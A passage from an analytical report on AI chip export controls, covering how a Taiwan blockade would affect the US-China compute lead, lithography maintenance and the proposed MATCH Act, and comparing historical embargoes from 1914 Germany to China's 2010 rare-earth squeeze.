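| None | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| China starts with 32 units | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 15 of the 50 units come from outside Taiwan | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Everyone adds chips three times as fast | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| China makes 10 units a year at home | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| China imports 25 units a year | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Taiwan's output returns after 25 weeks | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The 32 units come from CSIS's projection of accelerator numbers for the end of 2025. That projection gives a ratio of about 3 to 1, which probably understates the American lead because it doesn't account for the chips' speed. The original assumption that 90% of new compute goes through Taiwan is in line with Taiwan's share of the most advanced fabrication and TSMC's share of advanced packaging.

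Faster growth makes the loss of Taiwan much more damaging because most of any lead then consists of recent deliveries. AI chip sales have been growing very fast, so the row with triple additions may be more realistic than the original example.

Imports can reverse the result. The H200 rule caps a maker's shipments to China at half of its American shipments. If China bought half as much compute as the controlling states added, it would import 25 units a year. The lead would be 2.7 with trade open, and losing Taiwan would raise it to 4.4 because China would lose more than it could replace. The break-even point in this example is about 10 imported units a year. The more chips the United States sells to China, the more a closure of Taiwan would hurt China's AI industry, which gives China a reason to keep building its own.

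The lead can be converted very roughly into time using the estimates Barnett collected of how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer with 4.4 times less compute can match today's leader in about 16 months, compared with 19 months for a developer with 5.7 times less. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the delays are a little over four months and about five months. Two years without Taiwan therefore shortens the lead by at most three months in the original example. This assumes that both sides use the same algorithms and the same share of their chips.

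### Keeping the lead and losing the leverage

The existing stock of chips gives good protection to a government that only wants to stay ahead. Data centres in America would keep working through a blockade of Taiwan, and China could not take their chips away. In the example, even a 20-week blockade followed by a slow recovery would reduce the lead only from 5.7 to 5.5.

A blockade would leave Washington with little leverage over China from chip exports. In the example, the 5 units that China imports each year are a tenth of what the controlling states add for themselves, so Washington could promise them without giving up much. Without Taiwan, those 5 units would equal everything the controlling states could still add. An American government would be unlikely to hand them over during a crisis that China had caused, and Beijing would know it. Threatening to withhold new chips would not work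 either, because China would already be getting none.

Even before the fabs stopped, cloud companies and armed forces would try to buy every finished chip as soon as a blockade looked serious, so the chips still coming out of Taiwan would have buyers waiting. The controlling states could still rent out time on the chips they own, or refuse to. That option might be worth more than before because compute would be scarce, but the stock of chips would be fixed and their own firms would want to use it too.

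A quarantine could give Beijing some of the leverage that Washington lost. China could let its own trade with Taiwan continue while it inspected everyone else's. The CSIS games allow for this because trade across the strait makes up 37% of Taiwan's non-energy imports, and stopping it would hurt China too. The team cites a precedent from the American Civil War, when the Union blockaded the South but let its cotton go north to the textile mills. If China kept receiving its 5 units a year while the controlling states lost their 45, their lead after two years would be 110 / 35 = 3.1.

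Beijing could go further and let gas carriers through only if TSMC sold to Chinese buyers or stopped selling to American ones. Taiwan would then have to choose between following its allies' export rules and keeping its electricity. This is speculation, since neither the quarantine study nor the war games tested such a demand, but Beijing would need no more force than in the coast guard operation that cut Taiwan's power in half.

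The controlling states would have some ways to respond. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) recounts a proposal in a U.S. Army journal to bomb TSMC's plants if China invades, but that would destroy the chip supply for everyone. Kumar also describes a switch that lets ASML disable its EUV machines remotely, and says that the Dutch government has assessed it in simulated invasions. TSMC's machines also need parts and engineers from Dutch, American and Japanese firms, so Beijing could direct the fabs' output only for as long as the fabs ran without that support.

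## Spare parts and service for chipmaking machines

China's existing fabs depend on foreign parts and engineers, as TSMC's do. The fourth condition for chip leverage is that these parts and service come only from the controlling states. If it holds, a government can still affect machines that its firms sold years ago. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that losing foreign parts and service would probably spoil more of China's advanced chips and reduce their output over several years, but probably wouldn't stop production within months. Nobody has yet cut off upkeep for lithography machines on this scale, so that judgment relies partly on evidence from other chipmaking equipment and aircraft.

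### What wears out in a lithography machine

The DUV machines that matter most for Chinese AI chips are *immersion* scanners, which hold a film of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A fast one prints about 275 wafers an hour. Each pattern must line up with the one beneath it to within about 2.5 nanometres, roughly the width of ten silicon atoms.

The light comes from an excimer laser, which fires electric discharges through a gas mixture about 6,000 times a second. The discharges erode the electrodes and the fluorine in the gas corrodes the chamber, so technicians refresh the gas often and replace the chamber after tens of billions of pulses. A chamber that lasts 40 billion pulses needs replacing after 77 days of non-stop firing (40 billion / 6,000 = 6.7 million seconds), or about five months if the laser fires half the time.

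Pumps, valves, sensors and the seals around the water film fail less predictably. A scanner's patterns can also slowly move out of line without anything breaking, because light warms the lens and the tiny pins that support the wafer wear down. Fabs print test wafers, measure the error and correct for it, usually at least daily.

Drift does far more damage to advanced chips than to simple ones, because an advanced chip needs many more precise exposures. Suppose each critical exposure ruins a small share of the chips, and compare a simple chip that needs 5 such exposures with an advanced one that needs 30:

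| Chips ruined at each critical exposure | Good chips, 5 exposures | Good chips, 30 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 74% |
| 2% | 90% | 55% |
| 3% | 86% | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fab could lose half its good AI chips while every machine was still running. Multi-patterning makes the problem worse by adding exposures.

Other machines need just as much maintenance. The charged gas in an etching machine eats away at the machine's lining as well as the wafer, so fabs regularly replace the lining. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and other equipment, keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts.

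### Engineers, warehouses and repair centres

Engineers can do some of this work remotely, including reading a machine's data, diagnosing faults, adjusting settings and sending software updates. When the pandemic restricted travel in 2020, ASML specialists guided colleagues in Asian fabs through repairs by video headset. Fabs kept running, but freight was still moving that year. A new laser chamber still has to be delivered and then fitted by hand.

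ASML keeps urgent parts close to its customers. It has listed about a dozen warehouses in mainland China, along with training centres and a repair centre, and in 2025 it announced a new centre in Beijing for repairing and reusing parts. It has similar facilities in Taiwan and opened a campus in Hwaseong, South Korea, in November 2025, partly to repair parts there instead of sending them back to the Netherlands. In 2024, service and upgrades for machines already in use brought in €6.5 billion of ASML's €28.3 billion in sales.

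Regional stocks shorten the wait for common parts, but the most specialised modules still come from a few factories in Europe and the United States. Local warehouses could also matter in a dispute, because a ban would stop ASML from using its Chinese stock to serve restricted fabs but would leave the parts in China.

### Refusing machines, refusing parts and switching machines off

A government that wants to limit China's chipmaking can block new machines, cut off maintenance for those already in China, or have the manufacturer disable them remotely. These measures have quite different track records.

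| Form of denial | What is on record | When the target would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | ASML has never shipped EUV machines to China, and the Dutch have restricted some DUV machines since 2023 | As old machines fall behind, over years |
| Parts and service | American toolmakers left advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept working in them | As parts wear out, over months or years |
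| Remote disabling | Press reports of a switch for EUV machines in Taiwan, with no known use | At once |

The remote switch that Kumar described became public in May 2024, when Bloomberg reported it, citing unnamed people. The report concerned EUV machines at TSMC, which China would capture only by invading Taiwan. China's own fabs have no EUV machines, and there is no good public evidence that ASML can disable the DUV machines it has sold there.

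Manufacturers of other equipment have disabled machines remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The dealer tracked it to Chechnya and locked it, though the thieves could still break it up for parts. A fab could also take a machine off its network in advance to avoid a remote shutdown, but it would lose remote support. If ASML ever disabled a customer's scanner, every other customer would wonder whether ASML might disable theirs, so remote shutdown is probably useful only in a war.

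### Licences in The Hague and Washington

The American rules came first and have kept American toolmakers out of China's advanced fabs since October 2022. ChinaTalk calls the continued work of ASML and Tokyo Electron in those fabs a major gap. American firms can still service many older Chinese fabs, which may be why *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) mentions continued servicing by American as well as allied firms.

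The Netherlands began requiring licences for its more advanced immersion scanners in September 2023. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, taking over licensing that the United States had been doing under its own rules. The Dutch trade minister confirmed that ASML would also need licences for spare parts and software updates. The Dutch government can refuse these licences, but the requirement isn't a ban, and the Netherlands and Japan have continued to allow their firms to service machines that the firms could no longer sell.

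### The MATCH Act

Lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Its Senate sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying equipment "that they cannot build themselves", according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The original House text, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gives the clearest account of how the servicing rules would work:

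1. American officials press allies that make chip equipment to ban sales of all immersion scanners and some other machines to China. The allies must also refuse licences for parts and service at listed fabs.
2. After 150 days, officials certify that every such ally has complied or name those that haven't. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
3. For allies that haven't complied, the United States claims jurisdiction over the equipment itself and refuses licences for servicing it.
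4. If an ally later adopts the controls, Washington may lift its own. It must reimpose them if the ally backslides.

The text defines servicing broadly, to include remote and on-site repair, calibration, software updates, training and even sharing good maintenance practices. The fabs it lists include any that SMIC, Huawei or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have ever owned or controlled. Foreign-owned fabs already operating in China are exempt, which protects the South Korean memory plants there but also means that parts for the same kinds of machine would keep entering the country legally.

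The bill would cover Dutch machines because it reaches foreign goods with any controlled American content, and ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company it owns. Washington could fine a company that disobeyed or cut it off from American technology. ASML could hardly build scanners without that technology, so it would probably comply whatever the Dutch government thought. But ChinaTalk finds the wording vague on whether Cymer and its Japanese rival Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for a machine that ASML was not allowed to work on. It also expects officials to enforce no more than they must.

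ChinaTalk also describes the bill as nearly permanent. The House text expires five years after enactment, though Congress could renew it.

### The Dutch objections and where the bill stands

By mid-July, lawmakers had added the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk.

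The Dutch government objects mainly to another country setting its export rules. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He said the cabinet was also preparing for the US bill to pass.

In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The quarrel resembles the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, in which Washington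 withdrew its sanctions after European governments told their companies to keep working.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Chiu argues nearly the opposite, that continued servicing speeds up China's progress on its own immersion scanners, which are not yet ready for production. Both could be right, since a cut-off would increase the incentive to build scanners and reduce the help available for doing it. But Chinese firms have had a strong incentive since at least 2022, so a further ban would probably add less to it than Dassen, who has sales to protect, suggests.

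On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval needed and that negotiators had softened the servicing clause. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. If officials refused every application, as the April text required, the effect would be the same as a ban.

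Five days later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress for further limits on exports of advanced chip technology to China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to lobby against the act.

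The softer clause would suit a government that wants leverage, since officials could bargain with their power to grant or refuse permission. A mandatory ban removes servicing from negotiations, which suits a government that only wants a lead. ChinaTalk counts that as an advantage, because Beijing could no longer win concessions on equipment from the president.

### How Chinese fabs have coped so far

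Chinese firms have had plenty of time to stock up. A US House committee found that they spent $38 billion with the world's five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. If Congress passed the MATCH Act at the end of December, the 150 days would run to about the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. A fab that bought parts at twice its normal rate until the end of May would have an extra five months' supply. Officials who want the extension must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but that requirement refers to equipment, and small parts are much easier to hoard.

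Chinese fabs have also repaired and upgraded machines with second-hand modules, which dealers resell from scanners retired by older fabs around the world. According to ChinaTalk, unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry, and a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to replace the lasers. ChinaTalk rates Chinese etching and deposition machines, but not lithography machines, as at or near the level that advanced chips need. It says that if ASML's lithography machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China could end for some years.

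Finding engineers would be easier than finding parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire mostly Chinese staff for their Chinese offices and often use local subcontractors. If the companies left, these workers would still be there, probably on higher pay. But they would lose access to new software, the specialists who fly in for difficult repairs and the makers' data on how thousands of other machines fail.

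ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts believe all these machines would be inoperable within a year without foreign support. Its own assessment is that the fabs would not stop suddenly.

In October 2018 the United States cut off American exports to Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker. American engineers left while its fab was still being equipped, and the company halted its production plans within months. The plant had no experienced staff of its own and no stock of parts.

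SMIC's fabs were already running when American engineers left advanced Chinese plants in 2022. Its capacity rose from about 806,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 1,023,000 in the third quarter of 2025, counted in 200-millimetre equivalents. The share in use rose from 77% to 96%, which implies that output grew by nearly 60%. But most of those wafers carry older kinds of chip, and the Dutch company ASML was still servicing the scanners. SMIC's record therefore suggests that a working fab can keep running without American engineers, but it is weak evidence of what would happen without ASML's engineers.

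Figures for advanced chips are less reliable. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending export controls, which gave him some reason to choose a low number, and Huawei doesn't publish its own figures.

### Iran's F-14s

There are longer records of aircraft operating without support from their makers. Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution. Washington imposed an embargo that November, and Iran went to war with Iraq less than a year later. American estimates in the mid-1980s were that 15 to 20 of the fighters could still fly, but Iran flew 25 over Tehran at once in February 1985.

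Iran kept its F-14s flying by stripping some to repair others, making some parts itself and buying more parts abroad. In 2007, after the US Navy had retired its last F-14s, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus parts from them, and contractors shredded many of the old jets to keep components from reaching Iran. Iran still had F-14s in 2025, when Israeli strikes destroyed some on the ground, 46 years after the embargo began.

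A simple model shows how much the outside parts mattered. Suppose that running 100 machines for a year uses up the parts from 20 others, and that a share *s* of the parts comes from elsewhere. The number still running after *t* years, out of a starting fleet of N₀, is

N = N₀ × e^(−0.2 × (1 − s) × t).

For 100 machines this gives:

| Parts obtained elsewhere | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
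|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 67 | 37 | 14 |
| Half | 90 | 82 | 61 | 37 |
| Three quarters | 95 | 90 | 78 | 61 |

The 20% rate is a guess, but it fits the early F-14 record reasonably well. With no outside parts, the formula predicts that 28 of the 79 jets would be flying in February 1985, close to the 25 that flew over Tehran. It also predicts fewer than one by 2005, when Iran still had at least one working squadron. Iran probably kept more jets flying than predicted because it used foreign and home-made parts and flew the jets less after the war ended. Combat losses also complicate the comparison for the early years.

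### Russia's Western airliners

Russia's airlines had roughly 700 Airbus and Boeing jets in February 2022, when Western governments banned sales of aircraft, parts and maintenance to them. Many analysts expected large numbers to stop flying within a year or so. Passenger numbers fell at first and then recovered:

| Year | Passengers on Russian airlines |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 million |
| 2022 | 95 million |
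| 2023 | 105 million |
| 2024 | 112 million |
| 2025 | 109 million |

Aircraft parts kept reaching Russia through third countries. Reuters found customs records showing at least $1.2 billion worth of these shipments between May 2022 and June 2023. Airlines stripped some jets to repair others, and Russian regulators let them use parts and repair shops that the manufacturers had not approved.

Safety seems to have suffered. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, counted about 200 incidents in most of 2024, up from about 160 in all of 2023. The newest jets were hit hardest. By late 2024, about half of Russia's 66 jets from the A320neo family, Airbus's latest short-haul model, were out of service, mainly because their engines needed work that Russian repair shops could not do.

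Chinese fabs would have some of the advantages of Russia's airlines and some of the problems of Iran's F-14 fleet in getting spare parts. Airbus and Boeing have each delivered more than 10,000 jets of their main short-haul families, so parts are widely available. Grumman built only about 700 F-14s, and Iran has been the only country flying them since 2006. Immersion scanners fall in between. ASML has sold well over a thousand to a small group of companies it knows well, which should make parts easier to trace than those for a Boeing 737.

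The bigger difference between airliners and scanners is precision. A worn airliner that passes inspection carries as many passengers as a new one, but a worn scanner ruins more chips. Chinese fabs could therefore keep most of their scanners running and still lose much of their AI chip output. They could also move their best machines and parts to AI chips and accept worse results on other chips, as Iran presumably did with its most usable jets. A well-enforced ban would probably cut China's advanced output noticeably within one to three years, but the aircraft cases give little reason to expect production to stop completely.

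### Taiwan and South Korea need the same parts

The fabs that supply the controlling states depend on the same service network. A photograph with Stanciuc's article shows ASML air freight containers in a yard in Tainan, Taiwan, where TSMC has some of its most advanced fabs. TSMC also relies on EUV machines, which are harder to keep running than the DUV machines in China. Their lasers hit about 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and some of the tin settles on the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to clean or replace the mirror. Only a few hundred EUV machines exist, there is no real second-hand market, and only ASML could supply many of the parts.

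If China closed the airspace around Taiwan, TSMC would have to rely on its local stocks of parts, the ASML staff who live on the island and parts stripped from idle machines. Neither company publishes how many weeks of parts it holds there. If ships stopped as well, the fabs would probably lose power in seven to nine weeks, perhaps before parts became the main problem. If only flights stopped, fuel would keep arriving and a missing module could become the main constraint on production, especially for EUV machines. TSMC might bring some parts in by sea, though many need careful handling and the voyage from Europe takes weeks.

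South Korea has more possible supply routes. Aircraft could reach it from the east over Japan, and its southern ports don't face China. But its only land border is with North Korea, so Samsung and SK Hynix also depend on open air or sea routes.

Trains from Europe reach China through Kazakhstan and Russia in about two weeks. If the Dutch government licensed the parts, a Chinese fab could probably still get them during a crisis that had grounded flights to Taiwan. Western governments could refuse the licences, but that would not get parts to TSMC. Chinese plants also refine most of the rare earths in ASML's machines, which would give Beijing another way to hurt both ASML and TSMC.

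## How past embargoes were overcome or endured

Iran's air force and Russia's airlines kept flying under embargo because they found other ways to get parts. The economist Mançur Olson argued in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) that most countries could do the same with most goods. His argument challenges the fifth condition for chip leverage, that substitutes come too late to help the target. Past embargoes mostly support Olson, though less clearly for technology than for food or metals. China can already make usable AI chips on imported DUV machines, but it probably won't have an EUV machine that works in a fab before about 2030.

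### Why shortages do less damage than expected

Olson asked how Britain, which relied heavily on imported food, avoided famine in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, yet calories eaten per person hardly changed, the economic historian Mark Harrison writes in a VoxEU column. British farmers grew more, the government rationed the more luxurious foods, and people filled up on bread and potatoes.

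Olson concluded that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", so no good is essential in itself. A rich country uses grain to feed people, but also to feed pigs and brew beer. When supplies fall, it gives up the least valuable uses and pays more for substitutes.

Suppose a country ranks its uses of a good by value, and the value falls steadily from the best use to one that is barely worth having. If the country loses a share *x* of its supply and drops the least valuable uses first, it loses only *x*² of the total value. A country that loses 30% of its supply loses 9% of the value, and one that loses half loses 25%. A country that loses 90% of its supply loses 81% of the value, because by then it is giving up valuable uses.

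Between August and October 1943, American bombers wrecked factories around Schweinfurt that held about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity, but investigators later found no measurable effect on essential war production. German firms had large stocks, used plain bearings where these would do, and rebuilt the lost capacity at scattered sites. Wartime planners had often assumed that industry needed inputs in fixed proportions, so that halving the supply of ball bearings would halve tank production.

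Olson thought that substitution can fail. It works best when the country is rich and loses only part of its supply. Germany lost Romania's oil in August 1944 while Allied bombers were hitting its synthetic oil plants, which were a substitute for imports. By December, German plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel.

Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, builds on Olson to explain why economic attacks seem to fail for years and then suddenly work. Governments protect the war effort by making civilians absorb each shortage. The attack appears to achieve nothing until civilians have little left to give up, and then the war effort fails.

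*Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) adds that each round of substitution uses up the easy options and makes the next round more expensive. Preparing for an embargo can therefore backfire. In the 1930s, Japan and Germany cut the imports they could easily replace, which left them dependent on goods such as oil and high-quality iron ore that they could not produce enough of at any price. China may be in a similar position with chipmaking machines, since it has replaced a good deal of foreign equipment but very little of the lithography equipment.

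### Britain's plan of 1914

Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) argues that the Admiralty planned to do more than stop cargo in a war with Germany. It would withdraw British ships, credit, insurance and telegraph services together, so that the German economy would collapse within months. Britain owned over 40% of the world's merchant steamships, and London's banks and insurers served much of the world's trade. The government adopted the plan before the war and began to carry it out in August 1914, but backed down within weeks because the measures hurt British business and angered the neutral United States.

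Lambert's critics, including Barry Gough and John Coogan, dispute this account. Coogan's 2015 article calls the idea of a quick economic victory a myth. Harrison also disagrees and thinks Britain expected a blockade to wear Germany down slowly, alongside the French and Russian armies. Harrison notes that part of Lambert's story, about an early advocate of cutting off credit, rests on a lost paper. If Lambert is right, the plan is an early case of a state discovering that using its own chokepoint did it too much harm. Historians disagree mainly about what officials intended, and less about what the blockade did.

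In the First World War, the Royal Navy controlled the surface of the North Sea, and the German fleet returned to port after fighting at Jutland in 1916. But Britain's blockade covered only a narrow list of war goods until March 1915, and Germany imported through the Netherlands and Sweden. Britain could not close these routes properly until the United States, the largest neutral trader, joined the war in April 1917. By 1917, German imports had fallen to about 40% of their prewar volume.

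Prussian officials had drawn up plans to feed the population through two years of blockade, but stocks of Chilean nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives and fertiliser, would have lasted only months. The chemical company BASF solved that problem by making nitrates from nitrogen in the air. It could do so in time because it had opened its first such plant in 1913, before the blockade began.

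Germany's submarine blockade of Britain was also slow. The submarines took 14 months to sink the first tenth of the shipping they would sink in the whole war, and 33 months to sink half. In 1917 Germany's naval leaders began sinking ships without warning, expecting to starve Britain into surrender in six months. The attacks brought the United States into the war instead.

Germans did go hungry, but more because their own farms produced less than because of the blockade. Harrison estimates that the food available to them fell from 90.4 trillion calories in 1913 to 50.6 trillion in 1917. Lower output from German farms, which had given up men, horses and fertiliser to the war, accounted for 28.9 trillion of the 39.8 trillion lost. The blockade accounted for the rest, a little over a quarter.

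### Oil for Japan, 1941

The United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan in 1940. In late July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and officials then refused to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies took similar steps. Japan had been buying about 80% of its oil from the United States.

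The United States cut off Japan's oil through administrative controls, much as it restricts chip exports today. No navy enforced the embargo, and Japan's fleet was the strongest in the western Pacific.

The head of Japan's naval staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the oil stocks would last about two years, or 18 months in a war. Japan's synthetic oil programme was far behind its targets, so its position got worse every month it waited. Japan could give up its war in China, run out of fuel, or take another country's oil.

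Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies by the spring of 1942. Tankers then had to carry the oil home, and American submarines began sinking them. Oil imports peaked in 1943, fell by about two thirds in 1944 and almost stopped in 1945. Japan switched shipyards to merchant ships and pulled warships out of the Pacific battles to hunt submarines. According to Broadberry and Harrison, these measures postponed the economic collapse but did not prevent it.

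The oil embargo alone did not make Japan change course. It cut off oil that Japan could not replace, which is a large part of why Japan chose war. The fuel shortage that eventually crippled Japan came from a naval campaign that lasted more than three years.

### Western technology for the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted Western sales of weapons, machine tools, computers and chipmaking equipment to communist countries from 1949 until 1994. China faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union until 1957, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Only one of its 17 members, the United States, controlled the re-export of its goods from other countries, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

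Western naval dominance made little difference to the embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc, because smugglers moved them through neutral countries under false papers and the bloc had long land borders with Western Europe. The Soviet Union also had no stock that could run out. Its machines aged while Western ones improved, so it fell behind gradually, but production never had to stop.

The Soviet Union responded with a huge effort to steal, smuggle and legally buy the Western technology it wanted. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 report by an American expert panel, draws on Soviet documents that a KGB officer passed to the West. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet agencies filled more than 3,500 requests for Western documents and hardware. One West German smuggler, Richard Mueller, reportedly had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United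 States at one point. In the best-known breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled machine tools that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The suppliers were still tuning the software at the Soviet site two years later.

None of this closed the gap. The panel judged that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in technology with both civilian and military uses, and wasn't catching up. A 1986 CIA report put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind the American one.

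It is much less clear whether CoCom caused the gap. The same CIA report listed export controls as only "possibly" a factor and attributed the gap more to Soviet management, according to the American diplomat Merton in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Merton gives the example of 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold to the Soviet Union, where years later 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* describes late maintenance, poor customer support, and officials who feared that computers might help opponents of the regime. Soviet ministries also bid against each other for the same smuggled machines.

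Leese (2023) disagrees and argues that the computer embargo did put Moscow at a disadvantage, especially once Ronald Reagan's government combined it with demonstrations of computer-guided weapons. Galeev and Sastry also think that CoCom broadly worked, despite constant evasion. The evidence can't settle the matter, because a badly run economy and an embargo would both leave a country with outdated computers. Vincent Geloso and Albrecht Ritschl, two contributors to Broadberry and Harrison's project, conclude that the embargo's economic effects were visible but much smaller than the damage done by central planning. Their reading seems the most plausible.

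For chips, the panel's explanation of why copying failed matters more than the size of the gap. A stolen chip reveals its design but not how to manufacture it in quantity. Even American firms, with every process detail available, needed great care and a lot of time to build plants for their foreign subsidiaries. The panel made an exception for "keystone equipment", machines used to make many other things, such as the precision ball-bearing grinders that Moscow had bought legally. A few of those could matter a great deal. Lithography machines are probably the clearest modern example.

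China is better placed to withstand an embargo than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry note that Chinese firms sell technology to the world, whereas Soviet computers rarely reached even Eastern Europe. China has also recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, and it controls materials that chipmakers need. Export controls can also help firms in third countries. Merton recounts that strict American rules on satellite exports, introduced in 1999, strengthened European competitors. The American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

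### Turbine parts for the Siberian pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Its compressor stations needed large gas turbines, and European companies had contracts to build about 120 turbines using rotors (the spinning core of the turbine) from General Electric.

After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American designs under licence. The extension covered the European turbine makers and is the clearest precedent for how the MATCH Act would reach ASML.

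Washington did not intend to stop ships, so control of the sea was not at issue. When a Soviet freighter loaded British-built turbines at Glasgow in late August, Washington could only punish the companies afterwards by cutting them off from American goods.

General Electric had delivered just over 20 sets of rotors before the ban, enough for less than a fifth of the turbines. But the French company Alsthom held a licence to make the rotors itself. The Soviet Union was also building its own turbines, and it could use smaller ones in greater numbers. American intelligence analysts expected the country to meet its early gas deliveries anyway, partly by using spare capacity in older pipelines.

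Moscow hardly had to respond to the sanctions because Washington's allies opposed them. The British and French governments ordered companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, less than eleven months after imposing them and less than five after extending them. Siberian gas reached France through the new pipeline in early 1984.

The ban probably raised costs and pushed Soviet engineers to improve their own turbines. Because the allies kept supplying Western turbines, it did not show whether the Soviet Union could have managed without them permanently. It illustrates how little an embargo can achieve when other suppliers have the same design and their governments want the sale.

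### China's rare earths and Japan, 2010

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets, glass polish and electronics. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Within about two weeks, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding up rare earths bound for Japan.

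Beijing denied that it had ordered an embargo. Some scholars who later checked Japanese customs data found no clear sign of a complete halt, so "squeeze" is a safer word. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries that summer, which makes the two policies hard to separate. Either way, officials did not clear the cargo, and no ship was in danger.

The stoppage lasted about two months, and Japanese firms got through it mostly on stocks and on material that came through other countries. Japan released the captain on 24 September, before most buyers would have run short. His release may count as a success for Beijing, though the metals were only one of several kinds of diplomatic pressure on Japan.

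The squeeze had much weaker effects over the next few years. Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011, which gave buyers a reason to use less. Glassmakers recycled their polishing powder, and magnet makers learned to make do with less dysprosium, one of the scarcest of the metals. Japan financed the Australian miner Lynas and joined the United States and the European Union in winning a World Trade Organization case against China's quotas. Prices soon collapsed. The political scientist Eugene Gholz concluded in a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations that the market had adjusted faster than most people expected.

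Japan still depends on China, which supplies more than half of its rare earths and dominates refining. Japan used less and found a second supplier, which was enough to get through a short, partial stoppage.

### The five cases compared

| Target | Goods denied | Control of the sea | How long stocks lasted | Target's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Most imports by sea, in stages | Britain on the surface, with German submarines attacking | Months for nitrates, longer for food | Neutral ports, synthetic nitrates, submarine war | Hunger and defeat after four years |
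| Japan, 1941 | Oil | Japan nearby at first, later the United States | 18 to 24 months expected | War and capture of oilfields | Collapse by 1945 |
| Soviet bloc, 1949 | Weapons and advanced technology | Western navies, with little effect | No stock to run out | Theft, smuggling, copying | Still behind, for disputed reasons |
| Soviet Union, 1982 | Turbine parts | Nobody stopped ships | Under a fifth of the rotors | Own turbines, willing European suppliers | Ban ended within a year |
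| Japan, 2010 | Rare earths | Nobody stopped ships | About as long as the squeeze | Stocks, thrift, new mines | Supply resumed in about two months |

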